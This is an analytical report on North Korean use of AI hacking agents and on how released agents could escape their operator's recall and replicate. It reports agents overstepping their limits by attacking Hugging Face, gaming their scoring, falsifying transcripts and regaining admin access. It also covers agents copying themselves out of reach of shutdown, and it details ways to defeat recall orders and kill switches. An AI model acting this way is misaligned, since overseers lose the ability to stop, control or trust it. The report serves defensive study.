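Most of this AI use speeds up familiar tricks. Over five days in June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three different fake companies. Another group, Onyx Sleet, made more than 100 PDF files in August and September to lure South Korean victims. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft assessed that people still direct these operations, which have not become fully autonomous.

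OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* (2026) notes that Microsoft's report gave no number of victims or sum of money, and qualified nearly all its conclusions with words such as "probably". It is reasonable to conclude from the report that North Korean hackers use AI widely, but not that AI has made them much richer.

The security firm Expel attributes a group it calls HexagonalRodent to North Korea. The group offered programmers fake jobs and sent them a technical test infected with malware. According to Infobae, the malware collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 computers in the first three months of 2026. The wallets held up to $12 million, but Expel could not confirm that the group took all of it, because hardware keys may have protected some wallets. The hackers wrote their code with ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI programming tool,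 and left their prompts where Expel could read them.

Marcus Hutchins, who wrote the Expel report and had stopped WannaCry nine years earlier, told Wired that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but that few of them are highly skilled. He said AI lets the weaker ones run successful campaigns. This matters for safeguards because people who need AI to write their code will often be unable to check what the code does.

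### ARTEX

Until recently, there was little sign of North Korean groups using agents in the attacks themselves. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described hackers in general as making early experiments with agents, still limited by unreliability and operational risk. Since late October, Microsoft has seen two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, use an agent framework called ARTEX in their operations. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo identifies Onyx Sleet as Andariel in *북한 해킹조직, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 대량 제작*. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists both groups, along with Chinese ones, among those using ARTEX to speed up their existing work.

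ARTEX is open-source software for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own network to find the weak points. It has no model of its own and connects to one that the user picks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that the user sets the targets and a model breaks the task into objectives that the system can verify. Planner and worker agents then carry out the attack, and a reporter agent writes up the results. ARTEX adds no new techniques, but it is fast. A group aligned with the Chinese state went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

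Press accounts disagree about where ARTEX came from, when it first appeared and what happened to it. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* dates its first appearance to the summer of 2025. Microsoft gives July 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), and the FBI gives the same month in a bulletin covered in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026). The 2025 date is almost certainly an error. If ARTEX was released in July 2026, the two North Korean groups took it up about three months later.

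The developer of ARTEX, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew the public code in October and announced that no more public versions would follow. In November a Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks. TechRadar's report that the developer shut the project down is therefore partly right, as are other outlets' descriptions of a product on sale.

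People kept using ARTEX after its withdrawal because others had already copied the code. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were offering it for anyone to download. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers later found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people run the agents, exposed on the internet. Of these, 7,596 had first appeared after the takedown. The number of consoles is not the number of attackers, since one attacker may run several. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) notes that when the scanning company Censys found 1,465 consoles in early November, about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting.

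The episode shows that a North Korean unit can get a capable set of attack agents for free, within months, from a stranger who has since disowned the project. The unit need not have designed the agents or understood how they behave unsupervised. This is not a loss of control over agents in the sense used here, because people made the copies of ARTEX and choose its targets.

### Running a model without its developer

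When agents use a hosted model, the provider sees every request, so it can keep records, look for signs of hacking, refuse particular requests and close the account. Microsoft has done something similar with email, suspending 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created. Losing an account is often just a nuisance for a person, who can open another, but it is more serious for an agent running unattended, which cannot reason until it has another model.

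When the unit runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the developer can't see the requests or cut off access. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's file can remove the refusals with further training. ARTEX works with nearly any language model, including models altered in this way. Microsoft therefore warned, according to Infobae, that no single provider's safeguards limit ARTEX and that no company can see all of its activity from its own data.

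Kimsuky's use of local models, which the South Korean security firm Genians reported in August 2026, may be an example. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* describes the purpose as evading monitoring. Genians thought Kimsuky was moving from writing deceptive messages towards preparing attack tools. The finding has not been independently confirmed so far, and a local model that helps someone write code is still very different from an agent operating outside human control.

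A hacking unit that rents a hosted model gets some of the developer's safeguards whether it wants them or not. If it runs its own model instead, it has only the safeguards it builds or chooses to keep, and by the arithmetic above, it has little reason to build many.

### Why it might not happen

North Korea's leaders keep unusually tight control over what their citizens read, where they travel and whom they telephone, and would presumably dislike having software abroad that they couldn't control. Escaped agents could anger Beijing or lead investigators to the unit's wallets. The example leaves out the severe punishment an officer might expect for letting this happen, so the officer may really be weighing a modest bonus against the end of a career.

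However, the regime does accept looser control in return for money. In March 2026, Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer described the fake IT worker scheme on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026) as an extremely decentralized operation with thousands of people, whose cells use different tools and follow no single playbook. He thought this left them freer to try AI than the more bureaucratic hacking units, such as Jade Sleet. By October, Microsoft had put Jade Sleet at the top of its scale, so the bureaucracy did not hold it back for long.

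North Korea's leadership tolerates untidy management of its IT workers, but it might still refuse to release software that it could not recall, if it understood the risk. Pyongyang can order a worker home and has some leverage over one who would rather stay away, but it would have no such leverage over uncommanded agents.

The agents might also bring in too little money to be worth releasing. They could spend their earnings on servers, send them to the wrong address or report thefts that never happened. Check Point's researchers found agents in ARTEX control panels running large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, but the agents still failed and hallucinated successes. In the example, even the operator that bears only 0.5% of the harm needs $9 million in revenue to break even. If the agents' expected revenue is only $5 million, that operator loses $4 million on average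 and has no selfish reason to release them.

Directed theft works very well. The Bybit theft brought in thirty times the $50 million in the example, and the Binance theft in 2026 was four times larger than Bybit. Few people can carry out such thefts. If preparing the agents kept these people from an operation worth more than $41 million, the release would not be worth their time even on the careless operator's terms. The release might also spoil their next theft by putting exchanges on alert. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that present agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", as Help Net Security reports, and a theft on the scale of Bybit requires stealth.

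This last objection seems decisive for the best North Korean hackers, but much less so for everyone else. Without Bybit, the Chainalysis total for 2025 falls to about $520 million across all the year's other thefts. HexagonalRodent's wallets held at most $12 million from a quarter's work. A unit at that level would consider $50 million a great success, and it would not be giving up a theft the size of Bybit to get it.

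### When a unit might do it anyway

A careless release is therefore most likely to come from a lower-level unit that is short of money and skilled staff. Several conditions would make it even more likely.

Quotas might lead an officer to release agents with weak safeguards if superiors punish a shortfall and ask few questions about method. Suppose that an officer must bring in $10 million by the end of the year. Closely supervised agents would reliably earn $6 million, while agents left to themselves would be equally likely to earn $12 million or nothing. Both options earn $6 million on average, but only the second could meet the quota. The officer's calculation leaves out the harm to strangers and most of the harm to North Korea.

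Rivalry between units, which Sekoia's researchers think the leadership encourages, would have a similar effect. If one unit limits how far its agents can spread and another does not, the second may well report higher earnings, at least until something goes wrong. Rivals also have little reason to tell each other about accidents, so each unit might have to learn from its own.

Inexperience could lead even an operator that would bear much of the harm to release agents carelessly. In the example, the operator that bears 10% of the harm should expect a loss of $35 million. If its officers wrongly believe that the chance of escape is 2% instead of 20%, they will expect to bear only $8 million of harm and gain $37 million, so they would go ahead in good faith. Hackers who left their own prompts exposed to a security company may not estimate this chance well.

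The temptation would also grow if directed theft became harder. Exchanges may improve their defences, and investigators may freeze more of the stolen funds, as they did with part of the Binance money. A unit whose usual methods had stopped working would have less to lose by trying agents.

On the present evidence, it seems unlikely that Pyongyang would deliberately release agents without safeguards. It seems more plausible that a unit would loosen its control gradually, without anyone having to decide to give it up. The unit could begin with something like ARTEX and approve each target. If the agents did well, it might let them choose targets themselves and run for weeks instead of hours. It might then let them set up more copies, because it had more promising targets than staff.

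## How could agents stop answering to the state that released them?

A hacking unit that let its agents choose targets and set up copies would probably assume it could tighten its control later. Two earlier programs, Stuxnet and NotPetya, give reason to doubt this. Most experts think state agencies made both, and each spread well beyond its target even though neither used AI.

### Two programs that went too far

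Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The computers that control such equipment often have no internet connection, so Stuxnet travelled on USB drives and over local networks. In a February 2011 dossier, Symantec described several limits on its spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers from it. A copy could infect new drives only during its first 21 days on a computer. No copy would install itself after 24 June 2012.

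The Stuxnet worm spread beyond Iran. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside the country. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten original ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran, and concluded that the worm had escaped through those organisations' partners.

Most of Stuxnet's limits applied to a single drive or computer, so they slowed each step without capping the total. Starting from one drive, if every infected drive used up its three infections and each newly infected computer then infected one fresh drive, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 computers. The 21-day limit also restarted on every machine. Only the final date applied to all copies at once, and by then Stuxnet had been publicly known for two years. Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, quotes a Kaspersky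 researcher who thought the makers had chosen that date to end the mission.

The limit on what Stuxnet sabotaged protected outsiders better than the limits on where it spread. It altered equipment only where it found one particular industrial set-up, so it sabotaged nothing on most of the computers it reached. Agents that steal for revenue would not have such a narrow target, because they could steal from almost any cryptocurrency wallet.

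NotPetya was far more destructive. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), blames six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The charges are accusations untested in court, as the department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) points out. According to the indictment, on 27 June 2017 the officers distributed NotPetya for a little over three hours through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program.

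The attackers targeted companies that did business in Ukraine by choosing M.E.Doc. But NotPetya also searched for other computers on connected networks, and the indictment doesn't mention any check on who owned them. About two hours after the release began, it spread through a link with another infected organisation to Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, which lost its most important systems for about a week. FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery, and an American drug company spent more than $500 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost go as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. NotPetya also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft reported an attack the same day, although the indictment names no Russian victims.

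| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on spread | Three infections per USB drive, 21 days on each computer, one final date for all copies | No effective limit once it was inside a connected network |
| Means of recall | Orders through two web domains, until others redirected them | The indictment describes none for copies that spread by themselves |
| Reach | About 100,000 computers by September 2010, some 60% in Iran | Hundreds of victims worldwide |
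| Harm outside the target | Many unwanted infections, little known sabotage | Nearly $1 billion for three American victims alone |

The GRU officers may not have wanted to recall NotPetya. The ransom note was a ruse, since they had no way to restore the files, and several of them celebrated the attack. NotPetya therefore shows how far a program without limits can spread, but it is poor evidence of an operator trying to stop one and failing. Stuxnet is a more worrying precedent for a careful operator because its makers tried to limit it.

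### Five ways to lose command

Defenders may cut the command channel, for example by having a registrar hand the domain to a security company, by having police seize the server, or by having a government block the traffic at its border. This doesn't damage the agents, which continue to follow their last instructions.

Stuxnet lost its command channel in much the same way. Its two domains pointed to servers in Malaysia and Denmark, which its makers could use to run any program on an infected computer that had internet access. After the worm was discovered, others redirected the domains and the makers lost this ability. On 22 August 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran. It thought Iran had probably blocked the connections and that the worm was still spreading there. An operator in this position would lose contact with many copies at once, perhaps all in one country, but would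 still receive money from agents that earn it. If the payments stopped too, defenders would probably have removed the agents as well as cutting off the channel.

What the agents do next depends on their instructions for when no orders arrive. The unit could tell them to stop, but then it would lose money every time the network failed. By contrast, the makers of Stuxnet programmed its earliest known version to stop contacting its command servers on 11 January 2009 but to keep infecting computers until 4 July, so it would have spread for almost six months without checking for orders.

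The operator can also lose the means to give orders. Suppose that the agents accept only orders that carry the right cryptographic key, and that only one officer has the key. If he defects, disappears in a purge or wipes his laptop before an inspection, the unit can still write an order to stop, but no agent will accept it. A unit may also stop renewing domains and paying for servers once the income falls. The operators of the PlugX worm apparently stopped maintaining one of its command addresses. Outsiders would then see agents that keep checking an address that no longer responds. The unit might not notice until it next tried to give an order.

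An agent that sets up another agent has to pass on instructions, including the goal, the limits, where to look for orders and how to check them. It may shorten them, get an address wrong, or drop a line that has no bearing on earning money, which could well be the line about stopping. Ordinary worms mostly avoid such copying errors because a worm normally reproduces its own file exactly.

Even a low error rate could defeat a recall. If 1% of the three hundred agents in the hypothetical unit lack the instruction about stopping, an order to stop halts 297 and misses three. If the remaining three double in number every week, there are three hundred again in just under seven weeks, all of them without the instruction, so a second order would stop none of them. An order that seems to work almost everywhere, followed by a slow recovery in agent numbers from a few places, would be a sign of this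 failure.

Outsiders may seize or change copies of an agent. An agent running on a stranger's computer may leave its instructions there, and whoever finds them can try to replace its goal, limits or wallet. Strangers released a version of WannaCry without its kill switch within two days, and others kept ARTEX in circulation after its developer withdrew it. A stolen agent is uncommanded only if the thief cannot direct it either, but the original unit has lost control in both cases. That unit would see thefts that use its agents' methods while its own wallets received less and less money.

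The last possibility is that the agent receives a stop order from the right person and does not comply. A conventional program's code makes it stop, but an agent receives the order as text alongside its other instructions, and its model determines how it responds. If its instructions are to obtain as much money as possible and barely mention stopping, halting counts as failing the task. The agent may carry on, or it may set up a copy elsewhere before it shuts down. This requires only a goal that the agent can't reach once it has stopped, not a fear of death or a wish for freedom.

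A unit can avoid relying on the model's judgement by using a separate, ordinary program to shut the agent down. This works as long as the agent can't alter that program, which is hard to ensure on a remote machine that the agent administers. One clear sign of failure would be copies that confirm they have received the order to stop but keep working. Worse, they might report that they had stopped while the payments continued.

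An operator would often struggle to tell these cases apart, since a cut channel, a lost copy and a stolen copy can all leave the operator with no response. Cut channels, abandoned servers and altered copies have precedents in ordinary malware. Faulty instructions and agents that ignore an order to stop are newer problems, and the evidence about them comes from tests of AI agents.

### Who should be able to stop the agents?

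Defenders would want any order that stops every agent. If anyone can give it, as anyone could by registering WannaCry's domain, the agents will probably not last long after a security researcher finds it. A unit that wants its agents to survive will therefore hide the recall order, restrict it to a few people and make the agents less likely to obey unfamiliar orders. It may also want them to recover when defenders remove some of them.

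Each of these measures also hinders the unit when it wants to stop the agents itself. An officer who has lost his key cannot prove to an agent that he is not an impostor. If the agents replace copies that disappear, they may also replace copies the unit has just shut down, because a partial recall reduces the number of copies just as a partial police raid does.

Authenticated orders solve part of this problem. The operator usually keeps a secret key and puts a matching public key in every agent. Anyone with the public key can check an order, but only the holder of the secret key can write one that passes. Defenders who seize the command server then can't order the agents to stop or switch targets, though they can still block the operator's orders from reaching the agents.

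The unit must also protect the secret key from both loss and theft, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. If only one officer holds the key, no one can command the agents when he is absent. If five officers hold copies, a thief has five places to look and needs only one copy to take control of all the agents. Foreign investigators would gain the most from stealing the key, because they could then order the recall themselves.

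An expiry date built into an agent stops it without a command from the operator, so it works even if the channel is down, the key is lost and the unit that ran the agent no longer exists. Defenders also cannot trigger a fixed date early, so the operator gives up income but no protection against a takedown. An expiry date therefore requires the operator to give up less than any other answer to the dilemma, and Stuxnet shows that a state can build one.

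A fixed stop date, such as 1 March, applies to every copy, no matter when another agent set it up, but with a limit of four weeks the agents may never all stop, because each new copy can start its own four weeks. Both depend on the machine's clock, which may be wrong. An operator who likes the results can also extend the date. Stuxnet's developers compiled its next known version twelve days before the earliest one was due to stop infecting computers, and the later versions could keep infecting them until June 2012.

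A stricter design would make the agents stop unless they received fresh, signed permission at a set interval, such as every thirty days. This would be much better for everyone else, because the agents would stop within a month if the key was lost, the server was abandoned or the channel was cut, even if nobody noticed the problem. But defenders could also stop every agent by blocking the permission for a month, and they wouldn't need the key to do it. A unit that fears takedowns more than accidents would therefore reject this design.

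Signed orders and a fixed expiry date would together prevent many accidents with channels, keys and staff, provided the unit was willing to give up the extra income. They would help much less with the other problems. An agent that sets up a copy may leave out the date, a stranger who changes the instructions can delete it, and an agent that treats an order to stop as an obstacle to earning may treat the date the same way. The unit could test for this before release, but a unit in a hurry would probably test only whether its agents make money.

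### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their operator's intentions happened at OpenAI, which has much more expertise than most hacking units. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because the flaw did not allow the attack that the task required.

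*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, and OpenAI let them study the agents' records on its premises. Many agents, usually those given impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board in a system that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

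The hundreds of agents that attacked another company seem to have done so mainly to find out how their own test was scored, not to steal the answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the codes that would normally prove success. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their records and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so a list of permitted targets in an agent's instructions may give an operator only limited protection.

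OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. But the actions did serve the score, at least as the agents understood it. A unit in Pyongyang that measured its agents by a wallet's balance could have the same problem. Its agents might, without any change in their goal, try to increase the balance in ways the unit never wanted, such as stealing from a bank in China.

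The incident also shows how agents can pass instructions to one another. One agent became a coordinator and, by the investigators' estimate, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on. The investigators sampled thirty agents at random and found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. None of these assignments came from OpenAI. In a large group, an agent may take its directions mainly from other agents, which is different from an agent setting up a copy with faulty instructions.

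For a while OpenAI did not understand what was happening. Its technical report of August 2026 describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents already passing messages in the same evaluation programme. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the company closed several of the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found another route the next day. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

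Records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Their figures are approximate, because they had six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material. Even a small amount of falsification matters to an operator that relies mainly on its agents' reports for information.

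OpenAI halted the evaluation soon after it investigated an alert on 19 July, but stopping everything else took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, its staff reported that all work with the main model's family had ended, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. Agents based on a different model had also found keys and code left over from the earlier activity, and on 19 July they used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

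OpenAI had lost track of its agents and for a time could not direct them, but it could still stop them because the models ran on its own computers. The agents had adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP among themselves, but OpenAI ended the runs from outside, so the shutdown did not test whether they would have obeyed those signals from the company. The incident also does not show that agents could keep running on other people's machines without OpenAI's models.

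The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, weakened the safeguards and given some agents hopeless tasks. A hacking unit might reproduce these conditions without meaning to. It would want persistent agents and would remove the model's objections to hacking, and an agent ordered to rob a well-defended exchange could easily have a hopeless task. If OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last version in its own research systems, a unit with copies on rented and stolen machines abroad should expect to need much longer.

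### A test under threat of shutdown

A Chinese test bears more directly than the Hugging Face incident on whether agents will stop. A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory told agents to keep an online service running on a cluster of computers (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). An automatic process then kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources. The agents could start more instances in the same place, where the process would shut them down again, or set up a separate copy that the process did not touch. The researchers counted only the separate copy as full success.

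Of 21 models and settings, 18 started at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven set up a separate copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs. One model from the French company Mistral started extra instances in every run but never escaped the process. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs for each model, so small differences between them mean little.

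Some agents mistakenly made extra copies, which would matter to anyone trying to count them. In one run, an agent set up a working copy, saw that the original service was still shrinking, wrongly concluded that it needed more, and set up another. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of its runs. An operator might end up with far more copies than the task required because its agents could not tell when they had finished.

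The agents in this test were not disobeying anyone. Under their instructions, the service had to stay available and they had to take appropriate measures if it shrank, and no person ordered them to stop. The test gave them a cluster where they were allowed to create copies, so they did not have to find a machine on the internet, which is much harder. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results may be a poor guide to what current models can do.

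The test is still relevant to agents that earn money. An instruction to keep earning also implies staying in operation, and some models given that kind of instruction moved out of reach of whatever was shutting them down. In an earlier experiment, which Liu and colleagues summarise without giving figures, a threat of shutdown could lead models to replicate again even though their instructions prohibited it. This is closer to what a hacking unit should worry about, an agent that obeys a limit while it is earning well but breaks it when it is about to be shut down. A more direct test would tell agents to earn money, let them work for a few weeks, and then have the person who set that goal tell them to stop.

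## Could the agents survive and multiply without their operator?

If the unit in Pyongyang can't stop its agents, they will still stop when the rent on their servers runs out, unless they can pay it themselves or find somewhere else to run. An agent without an operator needs four things:

1. Access to machines, which it must rent or break into.
2. Enough computing power on those machines to run its model.
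3. Money to pay for that computing power, or a way to steal it.
4. New copies at least as fast as owners, hosting companies and police remove the old ones.

The first three abilities keep a single agent running, and the fourth determines whether any agents are left after a year, since every server eventually breaks down, changes hands or gets a more careful owner. Researchers have tested several of these abilities, first separately and then together, but mostly on undefended networks built for the purpose.

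### From single steps to a chain of copies

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine for a long time. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. None of the models tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. AISI reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a provider's website, but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access.

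North Korean agents would not have to get the weights out of a developer's systems if they used an open-weight model.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in the same spring that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could replicate. Those agents had direct access to the machine where the copy would go, so they didn't have to break in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, required agents to break into the other machine before copying themselves to it.

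Each agent in the Palisade study got a single prompt and no further help. The agent had to break into a named server, find login details there, and install a complete copy of a model along with the software that turns the model into an agent. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered test questions.

An open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights, a rough measure of its size) succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. A larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of the total. The 19% figure is more relevant to a hacking unit, which could train the model not to refuse.

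Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81%, but it installed the larger Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Its runs show how well a strong model can set up a weaker one, but they don't show that the weaker one could continue.

For the strongest models, breaking in was easier than leaving a working copy. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, nine months newer, took control in 35 of 36 runs and left a working copy in 29. Most of the improvement therefore came in moving and starting the model, and models that are better at programming will probably be better at this too.

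Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could set up further copies, using the larger Qwen model and starting new runs from the copies left by earlier runs. The model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. The servers had different flaws, so harder targets may explain part of the decline.

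The researchers then tried it on rented machines in four countries. The 27-billion-parameter model started in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. They stopped the experiment while the last copy could still continue. One successful chain proves that this is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work.

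The researchers also gave the agents a lot of help. They arranged the machines so that the same name always led to the next target, so no agent had to search for one. Every server had a known type of flaw, no defences, login details within reach and a graphics processor (GPU) large enough for the model. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding badly secured servers with such a GPU. Only a small share of servers on the internet have a GPU that large.

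### A worm that shares its computing power

Agents could get around this shortage if a few strong machines ran the models for many weak ones. CleverHans, a research group in Toronto, built a worm in 2026 that worked this way. According to Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, compromised machines with GPUs ran the models for agents on devices that could not, such as cameras. The worm used small, free models to look for each machine's weak points, such as reused passwords and recently announced flaws.

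The group ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that on average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations, which is better evidence of sustained copying than Palisade's three steps. The worm also had to find different ways into different kinds of machine. But the researchers had given every machine at least one real flaw and had installed no firewall, antivirus or intrusion detection. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, so that criminals would gain less from the work.

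The worm spread slowly compared with WannaCry. It took about five days to infect half of the test network, according to Gizmodo's *A fundamentally new threat*. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about four times, or about once every thirty hours.

Sharing computing power also creates a weakness. An agent on a camera can continue only while it can reach a machine with a GPU to do its reasoning, so the 20.4 copies were not all independent. Removing the few machines with GPUs would disable the rest, at least until the worm found another. Still, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the research, told Scientific American that the result was a "wake-up call" for people who work on defences.

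### Television boxes and the Kimwolf botnet

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether agents could run without data centres. The team looked at cheap household devices, which are numerous and poorly secured. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several separate tests.

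To test whether such devices have enough computing power, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model of roughly 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, an agent that needed 200,000 tokens to break into its next machine would take about six days.

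A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Mac computers. An ordinary worm needs a version for each type of machine, but an agent may be able to work out how to install itself when it arrives.

To test the whole cycle, the team connected eight simulated Android devices, left them without passwords and put an agent on one. The agent used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

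However, GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and could not fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on each device. No other open-weight model, including those small enough to fit on the devices, completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

If all of a hacking unit's agents relied on a model on one server that the unit paid for, the unit could stop them by switching the server off, even if they ignored every order. It would lose this option once the agents carried a good enough model with them.

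Anthropic also tested whether copies could learn from their predecessors. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that agents which inherited notes from earlier attempts improved from a 45% success rate in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The model stayed the same and only the notes changed. The notes could also pass on mistakes, including a missing instruction to stop, so a population might become harder to command as it got better at spreading.

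The company forecasts that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, and that small agents carrying their own weights will follow soon after, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A reasonable test would be whether a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can complete the eight-device sequence without GLM-5.2. Success would not show how the model would handle devices that have passwords.

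To estimate how far such a worm might spread, Anthropic used Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely). Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand TV boxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). People ran Kimwolf, and it contained no AI that copied itself, but it shows how many of these devices an attacker can take over in practice.

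Two million boxes would make about 133,000 groups of 15, each running one slow agent. But Anthropic had networked its 15 boxes together, while boxes in 15 different homes would have to exchange data over the internet for every token. Agents would also compete for the boxes with botnets like Kimwolf. Anthropic's researchers call their estimate rough because it depends on one type of device and one past botnet. They also expect making a copy to take days. Even a hundredth of the 133,000 would probably be more agents than Pyongyang meant to release.

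### When a population grows

None of these experiments measured whether copies would appear faster than defenders removed them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of that balance, which they borrowed from the study of animal populations. They divide time into intervals, each as long as an average attempt to add copies. If every agent makes its own attempt, then

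growth per interval = κq − μ

Here κ (kappa) is the average number of copies that a successful attempt adds, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and μ (mu) is the share of existing copies that disappear during the interval. Copies can disappear because someone finds them, their money runs out or they lose access to a machine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each success adds half a copy on average (κ = 0.5), since many of the machines that agents break into are too weak to host one. A quarter of attempts succeed (q = 0.25), and a tenth of the copies disappear in each interval (μ = 0.10). Growth is then 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.025, or 2.5% per interval, so 300 agents would become 600 in about 28 intervals. If 15% of the copies disappear instead, the population shrinks by 2.5% per interval, and 300 agents would become 150 in about the same time. Takedowns could therefore work without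 reaching every copy, because a modest increase in losses can turn growth into decline.

In this version, three agents have the same growth rate as three thousand. But the formula describes averages, and chance matters a great deal when there are few copies. Suppose that a recall misses three agents and that they multiply independently at the growing rate in the example, with copies appearing and disappearing one at a time. By a standard result for such processes, the chance that one agent's line eventually dies out is μ ÷ κq, which is 80% here. The chance that all three lines die out is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The three agents might rebuild the population, but they would be about as likely to die out without further intervention.

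Agents may also work together, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. In the cooperative version of the model, all N agents make one joint attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with their number:

growth per interval = κp(N) − μ

If the joint attempt succeeds, every agent can add copies, which would make sense if, for example, the group found a flaw that many machines share. More agents can explore more possible ways in, but with diminishing returns. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion, which depends on a number they call the collaboration gain, β (beta).

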